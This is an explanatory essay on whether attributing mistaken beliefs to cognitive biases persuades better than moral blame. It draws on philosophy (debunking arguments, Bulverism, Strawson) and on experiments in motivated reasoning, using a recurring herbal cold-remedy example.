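# Explaining mistaken beliefs by cognitive bias instead of condemning them: does it persuade?

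## What it means to explain a mistaken belief by a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency of human judgement to depart from a standard of accuracy or logic. Confirmation bias, for example, leads nearly everyone to notice the evidence that suits them and overlook the rest. A one-off slip, such as adding up a bill wrongly, is not a bias. Some writers on reasoning and disagreement recommend treating a mistaken belief as the product of a bias that everyone shares, rather than as a moral failing. They expect this to make the other person less defensive and readier to reconsider.

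The advice contains three independent claims: that a bias explanation offends people less than blame does, that it changes what they believe, and that people who know about a bias become less prone to it.

The usual alternative to a bias explanation is moral condemnation, which means telling people they are morally wrong and deserve blame for a belief or act. Motivated reasoning means seeking or weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. A father does this if he reads only the favourable reports on a school he has already paid for. Many biases involve no such wish, only a mental shortcut that leads to error. The difference matters for tact, because it is easier to hear that your mind took a shortcut than that you believed what you wanted to believe.

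### Who gives the advice

Implicit biases are automatic associations between a social group and a bad trait that can sway people's judgement without their awareness. The philosopher Jennifer Saul wanted everyone to acknowledge that they probably have such biases. Saul argued that if admitting to one means declaring oneself a bad racist or sexist person, few people will admit to it, and "we'll get defensiveness and hostility". In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* (2012), Holroyd quotes this passage and disagrees, arguing that people are sometimes to blame for the influence of their biases and that one can tell them so without calling them bad people.

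Employers have largely taken Saul's view. Scaife, Stafford and colleagues (2020) note in *To Blame?* that the bias training materials published by Facebook, Google and Starbucks all take an excusing tone. Facebook's course describes a biased test score as a sign that you are a product of the world around you, not a comment on who you are as a human being.

Other advisers also explain mistaken beliefs by bias but recommend saying something else to the people who hold them. James Stephen Brown, in the forum post *Cognitive Bias is A Feature Not a Bug*, calls an understanding of bias "key to negotiation and changing minds", but Brown's own method in an argument is to find out what the other person values and relate the case to that. Brown treats people's "rationality" as a bias only when they pose as perfectly objective. The social psychologist Carol Tavris, co-author of a book on how people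 justify their mistakes, said on the podcast Mindscape that a persuader's first rule is not to make the other person feel stupid. Tavris bases this rule on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their ideas clash. Someone who thinks "I am a smart person" and hears "you did something idiotic" can end the discomfort by rejecting the criticism. Tavris uses the theory to guide the speaker and does not suggest explaining it to the other person.

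### Error and conflict of interests

Calling a belief biased assumes that the believer has made an error, and in politics not everyone accepts that assumption. In *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) described two opposed views, drawing on a commenter's distinction. Mistake theorists see politics as something like medicine, with citizens as doctors arguing over one patient's diagnosis. Conflict theorists see it as war between groups with different interests. According to LessWrong's *Conflict vs Mistake*, mistake theorists blame society's problems on people who are bad at achieving common goals, while conflict theorists blame adversaries with incompatible goals.

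The two camps therefore disagree about what debate can do. Alexander illustrates the conflict theorist's view with an employee who debates a pay rise with the boss, when both know that they are on opposite sides and that power will mostly decide the outcome. The camps also disagree about racism. Mistake theorists consider it a cognitive bias, a false inference about other people, while conflict theorists think white racists correctly see that white supremacy puts them on top and hope to stay there. If the conflict theorists are right, these racists have made no error that a lesson about bias could correct.

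The contrast between mistake and conflict only loosely matches the contrast between explaining a belief by bias and condemning it. A mistake need not come from a bias. Alexander separates people who think that political errors are simple and stupid from people who think that the questions are hard and the evidence thin, as with the many conflicting studies of the minimum wage. Someone who is wrong about the minimum wage may have reasoned well. Seeing a conflict also doesn't require condemning anyone, since the boss and the employee can each think the other a decent person. Mistake and conflict can also overlap, because interests can produce errors. Alexander had imagined a hired expert who misleads the public on behalf of the rich. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) pointed out that even a conflict theorist would regard the public in this story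 as mistaken and open to reason.

Alexander's first essay was tentative, but in a later one, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, he argues more firmly that material self-interest explains little of politics. A rich person who would save $50,000 a year from a tax cut has almost no influence on whether it passes, so a purely selfish one would leave the campaigning to others. Alexander also compares a 2017 US cap on a tax deduction, which cost many well-paid professionals about 5% of their salary but caused little public fuss, with vaccines, which aroused enormous passion although hardly anyone on either side stands to profit from them. He argues that people support positions that make them feel good about themselves, and sincerely believe them. He calls this "normal cognitive bias", specifically motivated reasoning, and thinks strong enough evidence can still overcome it.

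These arguments rest on chosen examples, and they count against conflicts over money much more than against conflicts over status, which are central to Alexander's own account. Still, they show that in motivated reasoning the believer is mistaken and the mistake is also useful to the believer, which the simple contrast hides. A persuader therefore has to address both the evidence and whatever the belief does for the person. Alexander suggests, half-jokingly, that people who want higher taxes on the rich might offer them medals for job creation.

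### Six replies to one belief

A smaller disagreement shows more clearly what a speaker can say. Suppose a man has taken a herbal remedy for each of his last four colds. Each cold went away within about a week, and he has concluded that the remedy cures colds. Suppose also that good trials of the remedy have found no benefit. Colds usually go away within a week or two anyway, so his experience would have been much the same without it. A friend who wants to change his mind could give any of these replies.

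| Kind of reply | What the friend does | What the friend might say |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Says that the claim is false and gives evidence against it | "Colds clear up by themselves. In the trials, people who took a dummy pill got better just as fast." |
| Moral condemnation | Says that he is wrong in a moral sense and deserves blame | "It's irresponsible to go on believing that, and worse to push it on your family. You should be ashamed." |
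| Personal bias attribution | Tells him that his own belief comes from a bias | "That's confirmation bias. You remember the colds that went quickly and forget the ones that dragged on." |
| General bias lesson | Describes a bias as common to everyone and leaves him to apply it | "People see causes everywhere. A striker scores in new socks and won't play without them again." |
| Exculpatory message | Points out a fault and says that he is not to blame for it | "You've got this one wrong, but it's not your fault. Anyone would have thought the same after four colds." |
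| Sympathetic questions | Asks how he came to the belief and what it does for him | "I'd like to understand why you trust it. What were your colds like before? What do you get out of taking it?" |

Only the correction contains evidence about the remedy. The man could accept that he has confirmation bias and still be right about the herb, because people sometimes reach true conclusions through poor reasoning. He could also accept the trials and give up this remedy, then fall for the next one because he has learned nothing about how he reasons. Experiments on corrections therefore don't show whether lessons about bias work, or vice versa.

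The table also shows that a speaker can attribute a bias to someone and condemn the person for it, although the advice tends to present blame and bias as alternatives. Scaife and colleagues did this in an experiment with students. After a computer test, an experimenter told every student in both groups that the results showed negative implicit attitudes towards Black people. The experimenter then told one group that they were blameworthy, that such attitudes were morally unacceptable and that it would be normal to feel guilty. The other group heard that they were entirely blameless and should not feel guilty. Because both groups received a personal bias attribution, a difference between them could show the effect of blame, but not whether mentioning bias helps. A speaker can also excuse a person without mentioning bias, for instance by saying that the pharmacist gave him bad advice.

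Telling someone that their belief comes from a bias may not be gentle, even without any blame. Vitriol, O'Shea and Calanchini observe that people often respond defensively when training meant to reduce racial bias teaches them about their own biases. The man with the cold remedy may hear "You only believe that because of a bias" as a polite way of calling him a fool, which Tavris warns against. A general lesson about bias avoids the insult, but he may not apply it to himself. Sean Carroll, the host of Mindscape, recalled audiences at Tavris's lectures nodding along because the people they disagreed with behaved just as Tavris described, while almost nobody wondered about themselves. That fits the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself.

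People can ask sympathetic questions about a belief without a theory of bias. Tavris suggests asking why people believe what they do, how the belief helps them, and whether they see any problems with it or a better way of getting what they want. Julia Minson, who studies disagreement at Harvard, told Jill Anderson in *How to Disagree Better* (2026) that speakers should say outright that they want to learn about the other person's view, because most people do not expect their opponents to want this. She finds that people are very reluctant to say so, even when instructed to.

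One of the best-known stories of a changed mind is that of Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an extremist sect, and left after strangers on Twitter asked her curious, open-minded questions (Morgan, 2025, *We shouldn't assume bad intent from those we disagree with*). The journalist David McRaney said on the Braver Angels podcast episode *How can I change their mind?* that everyone he interviewed who had left a conspiracy community described an outsider who listened without judging. These stories come only from people who left, so they don't show how many others met a patient listener and stayed. As far as anyone reports, the listeners also didn't explain cognitive bias to anybody.

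In practice, speakers mix these replies. Saul's proposal combines a general lesson about bias with an excuse, and a company course may add a personal test score and practical tips. When such a course succeeds or fails as a whole, nobody can tell which part was responsible.

### The explanation that nobody hears

The friend can also think "this is bias, not malice" and say nothing. Much of the writing about bias and disagreement is about this private step. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, an essay for readers interested in rationality, starts from correspondence bias. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines this as the tendency to infer people's unique and enduring dispositions from behaviour that their situation can entirely explain. Yudkowsky argues that we do this most of all with enemies. Evil "mutants" are rare, he argues, so when an opponent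 does something monstrous, it is more probable that an ordinary person acted on beliefs that made the act seem right. He applies this even to the hijackers of 11 September 2001, but adds that it doesn't make their beliefs true or justified, or give anyone a reason to stand aside.

Yudkowsky wants to cure a bias in the observer, whereas the advice about persuasion concerns a bias in the person who holds the mistaken belief. The journalist Robert Wright makes a similar case to Yudkowsky's in 80,000 Hours' *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*. When a stranger is rude to a shop assistant, we conclude that he is a rude person, but when a friend does the same, we suppose he has had a bad day. Wright recommends cognitive empathy, by which he means working out how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily sharing the feeling or approving of the act. Tavris also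 separates understanding from forgiveness, which she treats as a later, moral choice.

A silent explanation has no direct effect on the man with the cold remedy, because he has heard no evidence and no lesson. It may make his friend kinder to him next time, which has some value, but a study of that effect would have to measure changes in the friend. Explaining silently can also be complacent. People who privately attribute every disagreement to the other side's biases may only be displaying naive realism, the conviction that they see the world as it is and that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

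### What counts as success

Researchers who test any of these replies must choose what to measure, and the choice often decides the verdict. In the cold example they could measure:

- belief: how probable he thinks it that the remedy cures colds;
- openness: whether he will read a report of a trial that found no benefit;
- stated intention: whether he says that he will stop buying it;
- behaviour: whether he buys it next winter;
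- willingness to keep talking: whether he would discuss the subject with this friend again.

He could do well on any one of these and badly on the rest. To end an awkward conversation, he might say that he will stop taking the remedy. He might stop because the price went up, but believe in it as firmly as ever. He might enjoy being asked about his colds and look forward to the next talk without changing his mind at all. Minson would count that last case as a success, and defines constructive disagreement as disagreement that builds a bridge to the next one. Students sometimes tell Minson that the method "didn't work" because a sister kept her opinion, and Minson answers that changing her mind was never the goal. Minson's goal is reasonable, but evidence that people achieve it does not show that they persuade anyone.

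To compare results across measures, researchers use an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In another experiment by Scaife and colleagues, some students heard the blaming message and others heard nothing about how they had done. When asked whether they intended to change their future behaviour, the blamed group averaged 5.03 and the other group 3.48. Dividing the difference of 1.55 by the standard deviation of about 1.8 gives a d of roughly 0.85, a large effect. On a test of implicit racial bias in the same session, the blamed group scored only 0.18 standard deviations lower, a gap that could be due to chance. Blame therefore appears successful if judged by students' intentions,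 but seems to have done little or nothing if judged by their bias scores. The larger effect is also less certain, because the researchers had planned only the comparison of bias scores in advance and treated the question about intentions as exploratory.

An explanation can succeed in reducing blame but also weaken support for addressing the bias. Onyeador, Daumeyer and colleagues (2019) gave people accounts of discrimination that attributed it to either implicit bias or explicit, conscious bias. Participants held the perpetrators less accountable when the bias was implicit. In at least some circumstances, they also expressed less concern about the bias and less support for efforts to reduce it.

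## Philosophical arguments for and against explaining beliefs by bias

A man believes that a herb shortens his colds, and a friend tells him that he remembers only the quick ones. This seems to count against his belief, even though the friend has said nothing about the herb. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by appealing to how it arose rather than to evidence about its subject. Anyone who explains a person's mistake by a bias is using one, so it matters when these arguments are sound and how much they prove.

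### The debunking argument and the genetic fallacy

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the argument in three steps:

- Causal premise: a process X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is "off track", which means that it does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

Someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe has no justification for the resulting belief, because the coin has no connection with the facts. Most influences that don't track the truth are less random. Kahane mentions a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think the same if he did the opposite. On some theories, her belief is justified as long as she doesn't know this about herself. Once someone points it out, she can't reasonably keep the belief on the same basis. Kahane calls such a discovery an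 undermining defeater, which removes the belief's support without providing evidence for the opposite view.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the off-track process has to leave no room for one that tracks the truth. An off-track cause somewhere in the history of a belief is not enough. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. A belief with an off-track origin can also later be supported by good reasons. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane points out that even if the disease gave Marx the idea, it may have driven him to look for good reasons, and those reasons may have sustained the belief. Similarly, if the man with the remedy had gone on to read a sound trial in its favour, confirmation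 bias would explain only how his belief began.

These are questions of fact. Nichols (2014) observes in *Process Debunking and Ethics* that debunking arguments often depend on empirical premises about the beliefs in question. Besides knowing that confirmation bias exists, the friend needs some reason to think it produced this man's belief.

The epistemic premise raises a different difficulty, because the same mental habit can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. Concluding that one event caused another because it came first works well for someone who has touched a hot stove, but badly for someone whose illness would have ended by itself. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, notes that philosophers have trouble saying how broadly to define a belief-forming process. The man's reasoning could be described as "learning from experience", which sounds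 respectable, or as "generalising from four colds", which does not.

People who take a belief's origin as proof that it is false commit the genetic fallacy. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. It would be a fallacy to conclude from this that her position is wrong, or to conclude that it is right if it had cost her campaign donations. Still, a belief's origin is sometimes good evidence of whether it is true. If someone with normal eyesight sees a cat on a mat a few feet away in daylight, we can infer from how the belief arose that the cat is probably there.

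Klement argues that this kind of reasoning supports beliefs much more easily than it refutes them. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy gives no reason to think it false. Only an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces more false beliefs than true ones, would give such a reason. Such processes are rare, though Klement allows that a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe might be an example.

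Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *The Genetic Fallacy*. He argues that appealing to an idea's origin is a fallacy when other evidence exists and the speaker treats the origin as settling the question. For example, the chemist Kekulé got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky adds that people do need to consider where an idea came from when clear evidence is lacking.

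### How much support a bias removes

An example with invented figures shows how discovering a bias affects a belief. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that the remedy works, then learns that the man believes in it. How much this should raise the onlooker's estimate depends on how often a man like him would believe in a remedy that works, compared with one that doesn't.

Suppose he would come to believe in a remedy 90% of the time if it worked and 10% of the time if it was useless. Among 1,000 such men, each with a different remedy, 300 have one that works, and 270 of them become believers. Of the 700 with useless remedies, 70 become believers. So 270 of the 340 believers, or about 79%, are right. On these assumptions, the man's belief is rather good evidence that his remedy works.

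The onlooker then remembers that colds go away by themselves and that people forget the ones that linger. A man like this would probably come to believe in a useless remedy 80% of the time. That makes 560 mistaken believers and 270 correct ones, so the chance that the remedy works falls to about 33%.

| Chance of believing in a useless remedy | Believers who are right | Believers who are wrong | Probability that the remedy works |
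|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 80% | 270 | 560 | 33% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

In the last row, the man would be equally likely to believe in the remedy whether it worked or not. His belief is therefore no evidence either way, and the onlooker's estimate returns to the original 30%. No bias, however severe, can lower the estimate below that unless it is anti-reliable in Klement's sense. If the man were a contrarian who came to believe in 90% of useless remedies but only 30% of working ones, his belief would be evidence against the remedy, and the estimate would drop to about 13%.

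Negative trials can lower confidence in a remedy without any such limit. Suppose a trial would find no benefit 90% of the time if the remedy is useless and 10% of the time if it works. One negative trial would lower the onlooker's confidence that it works from 79% to 30%, roughly as far as the discovery of the bias did. Knowing about both would lower it to 5%, and a second negative trial would lower it further. A friend who explains the bias and stops there has therefore given the man a reason to be unsure, and if the remedy is cheap and harmless, he might sensibly go on taking it.

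Debunking can do more damage to beliefs that no experiment can test, such as the belief that pain is bad in itself. Kahane points out that people support some beliefs about value with other beliefs, but eventually they have to rely on intuition. If a debunker shows that such an intuition came from a process that doesn't track the truth, the person may have no other support for the belief.

### Lewis's objection

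C. S. Lewis complained in the 1940s that explanations of this kind had become a way of avoiding argument. He described people who assume that an opponent is wrong and then busily explain how he became so silly (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). Lewis named this vice "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor, and insisted that "you must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". The only way to find out whether someone's sum is correct is to work through it, not to speculate about what answer he was hoping for.

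Lewis also distinguished the ordinary causes of a belief from reasons, which are a special kind of cause. A reader commenting on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a line in which the Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while claiming to have reasons himself. Able people do this too. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, recalls that the philosopher Hilary Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick argued about politics patiently and at length but never agreed. Putnam concluded that a certain complex of emotions and judgements had left Nozick without the necessary sensitivity.

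By Lewis's rule, the friend should begin with the trials and only then explain how four ordinary colds could mislead anyone. A friend who begins with the bias assumes the man's belief is mistaken, which is what the man disputes.

But Lewis's rule is too strict to apply in every case. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a listener at a school music contest thinks that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount his opinion without first proving that Kirsten played better. People hear far more claims than they can check, and judging some sources to be biased is one way to cope. Lewis's rule applies to anyone who wants to conclude that the remedy doesn't work, but not to someone who is only deciding how far to trust the man's word about it.

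Ballantyne then asks what entitles anyone to call an opponent biased. If it were enough to believe that a clever, well-informed opponent is wrong, people could dismiss everyone who disagreed with them, including those who know more than they do. A charge of bias has a better basis when the evidence is overwhelming and the other person has seen it, as with members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs from space. Few of the disagreements that people care about are so one-sided. In the others, an accuser can point to something that usually distorts judgement, such as being a contestant's father, unless something is known to cancel it out. Aksel's father, for example, might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism.

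Some people instead infer that the other side must be at fault because they are confident that they themselves are unbiased. Ballantyne argues that anyone who knows about the bias blind spot should distrust that confidence, because people usually can't detect their own biases by introspection. He compares such people to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning even though it seems clear to her, so she can't rely on her fuel calculations until an instrument shows that she has enough oxygen. People need a similar outside check before they declare themselves the unbiased party, and they seldom have one. Ballantyne concludes that debunking an opponent is often unreasonable, and that disagreement should make people less sure of their own views more often than they would like.

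### Knowledge of bias as ammunition

Yudkowsky gave a related warning in the 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He had told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time, then hastily added that she should apply this scepticism evenly, including to herself. She replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time. An acquaintance learned the same fact, announced that experts could not be trusted, and then made an elaborate and doubtful forecast of his own. Yudkowsky also told this man that clever people can use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of doing this but did not point to any flaw in his argument.

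Yudkowsky calls such a reply a "Fully General Counterargument", because people can use it against anything. He also cites experiments by Taber and Lodge, in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning. His own cases are anecdotes and don't show how common the problem is, but the logic is sound. An objection that people can make to true and false beliefs alike can't help them tell the two apart. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel had already complained in a 1934 logic textbook that anyone could "refute" any argument by inventing an unflattering story about how its author came to hold it. As a remedy, Yudkowsky now tries never to mention overconfidence until he has explained how people pick holes in arguments they dislike.

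Biases also tend to push in both directions. For example, people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so someone who has just watched footage of collapsed buildings may worry too much about earthquakes, while someone who has never felt a tremor may worry too little. A long list of biases that lead people to underrate the risk proves nothing, since an equally long list could be made of biases that lead people to overrate it. The calculation above depends on how much more often a belief would arise if it were true than if it were false, and naming a bias doesn't provide that number.

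Kahane finds the same problem in moral philosophy. Most people feel that it is worse to save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it than by diverting it so that it kills one. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer argue that this feeling deserves no weight because it comes from an evolved horror of violence at close quarters. Kahane replies that if evolution does not lead people to true beliefs about values, the argument casts doubt on their evaluative beliefs in general, including those Greene and Singer want to keep.

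### Is a bias explanation more respectful than blame?

An explanation can be accurate and still be a poor way to treat someone. Philosophers usually discuss this in terms taken from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson started from the resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings with which people respond to one another's good or ill will. When we are open to such feelings about someone, we take what Strawson calls a participant attitude, the attitude of one person involved with another. The objective attitude instead treats the other person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". It can include pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. Strawson writes that we can negotiate with a person we see wholly in this way, but can only pretend to reason with them.

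We naturally take the objective attitude towards very young children and people with severe mental illness. Strawson adds that we can also take it for a while towards normal adults, out of curiosity, to help with policy, or as a refuge from the strains of involvement. Many people will have used it as a refuge during family arguments about politics.

Strawson also distinguishes two kinds of plea. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" suggest that a person is not to blame for a particular injury, but they still treat him as a responsible adult. "He's only a child" and "that's purely compulsive behaviour" exclude him, at least temporarily, from the people we hold responsible at all. A bias explanation can resemble either. "Nobody could have told from four colds" is like "he didn't know". "That's just your confirmation bias talking" is closer to calling him compulsive, because it implies that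 nothing he says about the remedy needs an answer.

The advice to describe a bias as one everyone shares fits the milder plea. Strawson argued that not everyone can be abnormal. By the same reasoning, a bias that everyone has can't disqualify the man from argument without also disqualifying his friend.

Strawson was writing about injuries, but Regina Rini applies similar ideas to moral beliefs. In *Contingency inattention* (2020), Rini argues that we must think of others as moral agents and not merely as causal objects, even though we know that all moral beliefs have chance histories. Rini considers it a kind of disloyalty to answer a sincere moral conviction with an account of what caused it. In *A moral critique of psychological debunking* (2021), Smyth replies that causal accounts can also be flattering. Suppose someone advises a friend to seem mild and unambitious at work. The adviser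 would be pleased if a bystander said the advice came from real care and long experience, but humiliated if the bystander said, "You're only afraid she'll get the positions you want." For Smyth, the harm comes from the discreditable cause, which lowers a person's standing and marks them as unreliable.

Smyth thinks such remarks can be acceptable, but only if the speaker is reasonably sure of the cause and that it is a bad one, has a worthwhile aim, has grounds to think the remark will achieve it, and expects the good to outweigh any side effects. Smyth thinks speakers often fail the first condition. People who call angry student protesters "snowflakes" imply that the students would be angry about almost anything, which a video of one protest can't show. A judge's record is better evidence. If a judge gives Black defendants sentences 50% longer than others receive for the same crimes, and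 nothing else explains the gap, it is fair to accuse the judge of hidden racism.

Like Tavris, Smyth expects people who feel humiliated to reject the charge, so he doubts that debunking someone in public will reform him. He offers no experimental evidence for this prediction. He recommends building trust first and then raising the charge only as a possibility. His criticism also targets explanations that cite unsavoury motives such as envy and selfishness. It has less force against explanations that cite a shared mental shortcut, although the man with the remedy would still hear that he reasons badly.

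The best argument that blame is more respectful than diagnosis follows from Strawson's distinction. Blaming the man treats him as someone who could have done better and who owes other people an answer. He can reply, for example, that he did look into the matter or that he has harmed nobody. A diagnosis is harder to answer because the speaker can treat every reply as another symptom.

On the other side, Sommers denies in *The Objective Attitude* (2007) that giving up blame means treating people coldly. He believes that nobody, himself included, truly deserves praise or blame, so he is not singling anyone out. People who gave up blame would still love their friends, recoil from cruelty and recognise that human beings sometimes respond to reasons. Sommers adds that Strawson gives little or no argument for the claim that we can't reason with people we view objectively.

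One of Sommers's examples may strengthen Strawson's case. Sally, who has given up blame, regards the burglar who emptied her house much as she would a tree that had fallen on it, and wants him in prison only to prevent more crime. That sounds like managing him. For mistaken beliefs, though, Sommers's argument is stronger. The friend can sincerely decline to blame the man, explain how the mistake arose, show him the trials and listen seriously to his reply. The explanation becomes disrespectful when the friend uses it as a reason to stop listening. Blame can be disrespectful in the same way if the speaker has already decided that the man cannot be reasoned with.

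### Blame for implicit bias

Philosophers have argued about blame most thoroughly in connection with implicit bias. Saul (2013) and Vargas (2017) hold that blaming people for such bias makes them less willing to accept that they have it, or less motivated to address it. Madva (2017), in *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*, calls theorists "Exonerators" if they think such blame would be both unfair and counterproductive. He quotes the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who wrote in 1987 that individuals can't be blamed for unconscious attitudes that are inescapable in a racist culture, and that people would resist a remedy less if nobody needed to blame them.

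Holroyd disputes the charge of unfairness. Madva reports that Holroyd cites evidence that people do not inevitably acquire these biases. Holroyd also argues that requiring awareness and control before holding anyone responsible would be too demanding, because nobody is aware of, or controls, everything that influences their actions. Madva agrees with much of this but thinks it concedes too much, because people do have some awareness of their biases. In a 2014 study by Hahn and colleagues, participants predicted their own scores on a test of implicit bias with impressive accuracy, even when the researchers had told them almost nothing about it. In a 1991 study by Devine and colleagues, more than 70% of participants admitted that how they would react in situations such as a Black person sitting down next to them on a bus differed significantly from how they should react.

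Other evidence counts against Madva. In a 2002 study by Dovidio and colleagues, white students who disavowed racism generally thought a conversation with a Black partner had gone well, while the partners tended to think the students were consciously prejudiced. Madva suggests that stress, wishful thinking or fear of appearing racist kept the students from noticing or reporting their own unease. He compares implicit biases to moods. A man who snaps at a colleague because he is in a bad mood may be only half aware of the mood, but we still hold him partly responsible. Madva argues that because responsibility comes in degrees, a person who is partly aware of a bias is partly responsible for acting on it.

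The argument applies less well to a bias like the one behind the cold remedy. A person can notice feeling uncomfortable on a bus, but he can't feel himself forgetting the slow colds. If the man did notice a cold that dragged on and brushed the thought aside, he has less of an excuse. He also has less of an excuse once his friend has explained the bias, because he can no longer say he didn't know.

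Whether people deserve blame is a separate question from whether blaming them works, though Lawrence moved from one claim to the other within a few sentences. Blame may only make a person who deserves it stubborn, and a scolding may improve the behaviour of someone who is innocent. Madva asks in this paper whether people really are blameworthy, and makes the strategic case for holding them responsible elsewhere. Strawson had noticed the same distinction in 1962. Some philosophers justified blame by its success in regulating behaviour, and Strawson has their critics reply that this is not even the right sort of basis for blame as people understand it. The prediction that blame causes hostility is about how people react, so Scaife and colleagues tested it experimentally.

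Keeping the questions apart also shows how the persuader could be tempted into dishonesty. Suppose the friend thinks the man is partly to blame, because he ignored the trials when someone showed them to him, but expects him to listen better if told it wasn't his fault. The friend can avoid the subject of blame without being dishonest. But if he told the man he was blameless in order to persuade him, he would be managing him in the way Strawson described.

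## Experiments on motivated reasoning and resistance to evidence

People who recommend explaining a mistaken belief by bias instead of blaming the person expect that person to be defending the belief. The man with the cold remedy may be looking for flaws in the trials because he has recommended the remedy to his whole family and would hate to have been wrong. His friend could then sensibly begin by making him less defensive. But he may also reject the trials because four quick recoveries seem to him better evidence than research by people he has never met. In that case he has nothing to defend, and the friend needs to explain why trials are better evidence than four colds.

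### Judging evidence by its conclusion

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic experiment in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the student read the result first, then a fuller description with critics' objections and the investigators' replies, and rated how convincing the study was from −8 to 8. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a better method could not explain a preference for one side.

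Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 on average and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Reading the same mixed evidence seemed to make the two groups disagree more. When the researchers asked the students how their attitudes had changed after reading everything, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

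*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) looked more closely at how people treat arguments they dislike. Yudkowsky cited its experiments in his warning about clever people. Taber and Lodge tested 126 students in one experiment and 136 in another, on gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, which were labelled only by source. In another, they rated four arguments for a policy and four against. The arguments came from real interest groups and parties. The researchers repeatedly told the students to be even-handed and said they would have to explain the issue to others.

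Most students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, though those who knew least or cared least rated the two sides about equally. Students also spent longer on opposing arguments. The average difference was only a second or two, but it was four to seven seconds among those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly. In the second experiment, students wrote down more thoughts about opposing arguments, and nearly all of those thoughts were critical. When they could choose what to read, knowledgeable students opened arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

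Taber and Lodge thought the students were trying to be fair and didn't notice that they were failing.

Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe something merely because they want to. They need a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. What they want to believe influences which memories and rules of thumb they use to build it. Someone who wants to do well at university, for example, may recall past successes more easily than failures, and may think of reasons why their own personality, whether outgoing or shy, makes them a good student. They don't realise that they could have built a case for the opposite conclusion. If the evidence against the conclusion they want is strong enough, they fail to find a justification and accept the bad news.

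On this account, the friend is more likely to change the man's mind by weakening his reasons than by telling him "you only believe that because you want to", since the man can't keep the belief for long without those reasons.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people had a motive to be accurate because they expected to justify their judgements to others. They relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock varied the timing, this effect appeared only if people knew they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the information. Telling people to be accurate did not reduce some other biases, such as hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one had seen it coming. Kunda explains that people can't switch to a better way of reasoning if they don't have one. Many errors therefore persist even in people who want to be right,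 and it would be a mistake to tell them that they believe what they want to believe.

### Whether unwelcome evidence backfires

The 1979 experiment measured change poorly, because Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students to report how far their own views had moved instead of comparing their views before and after. Taber and Lodge called this evidence of polarization "unconvincing" and noted that many attempts to reproduce it with before-and-after measures had failed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people, but not many, move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Others start out neutral and form a moderate opinion, which Kuhn and Lao thought researchers should not count as polarization.

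The experiment also had no comparison group that read only one side. Even in 1979, students seemed less stubborn at first than they did by the end. After seeing only the card with the unwelcome result, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 0.7 points against it, and opponents said they had moved 0.4 points towards it. The groups moved further apart only after they read the details and criticisms, which gave them material for objections.

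The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got the original results, including the self-reported polarization. They also randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved towards the view that the evidence supported. Coppock has since found in many other survey experiments that opposed groups who read the same information tend to move in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the initial gap between them remains.

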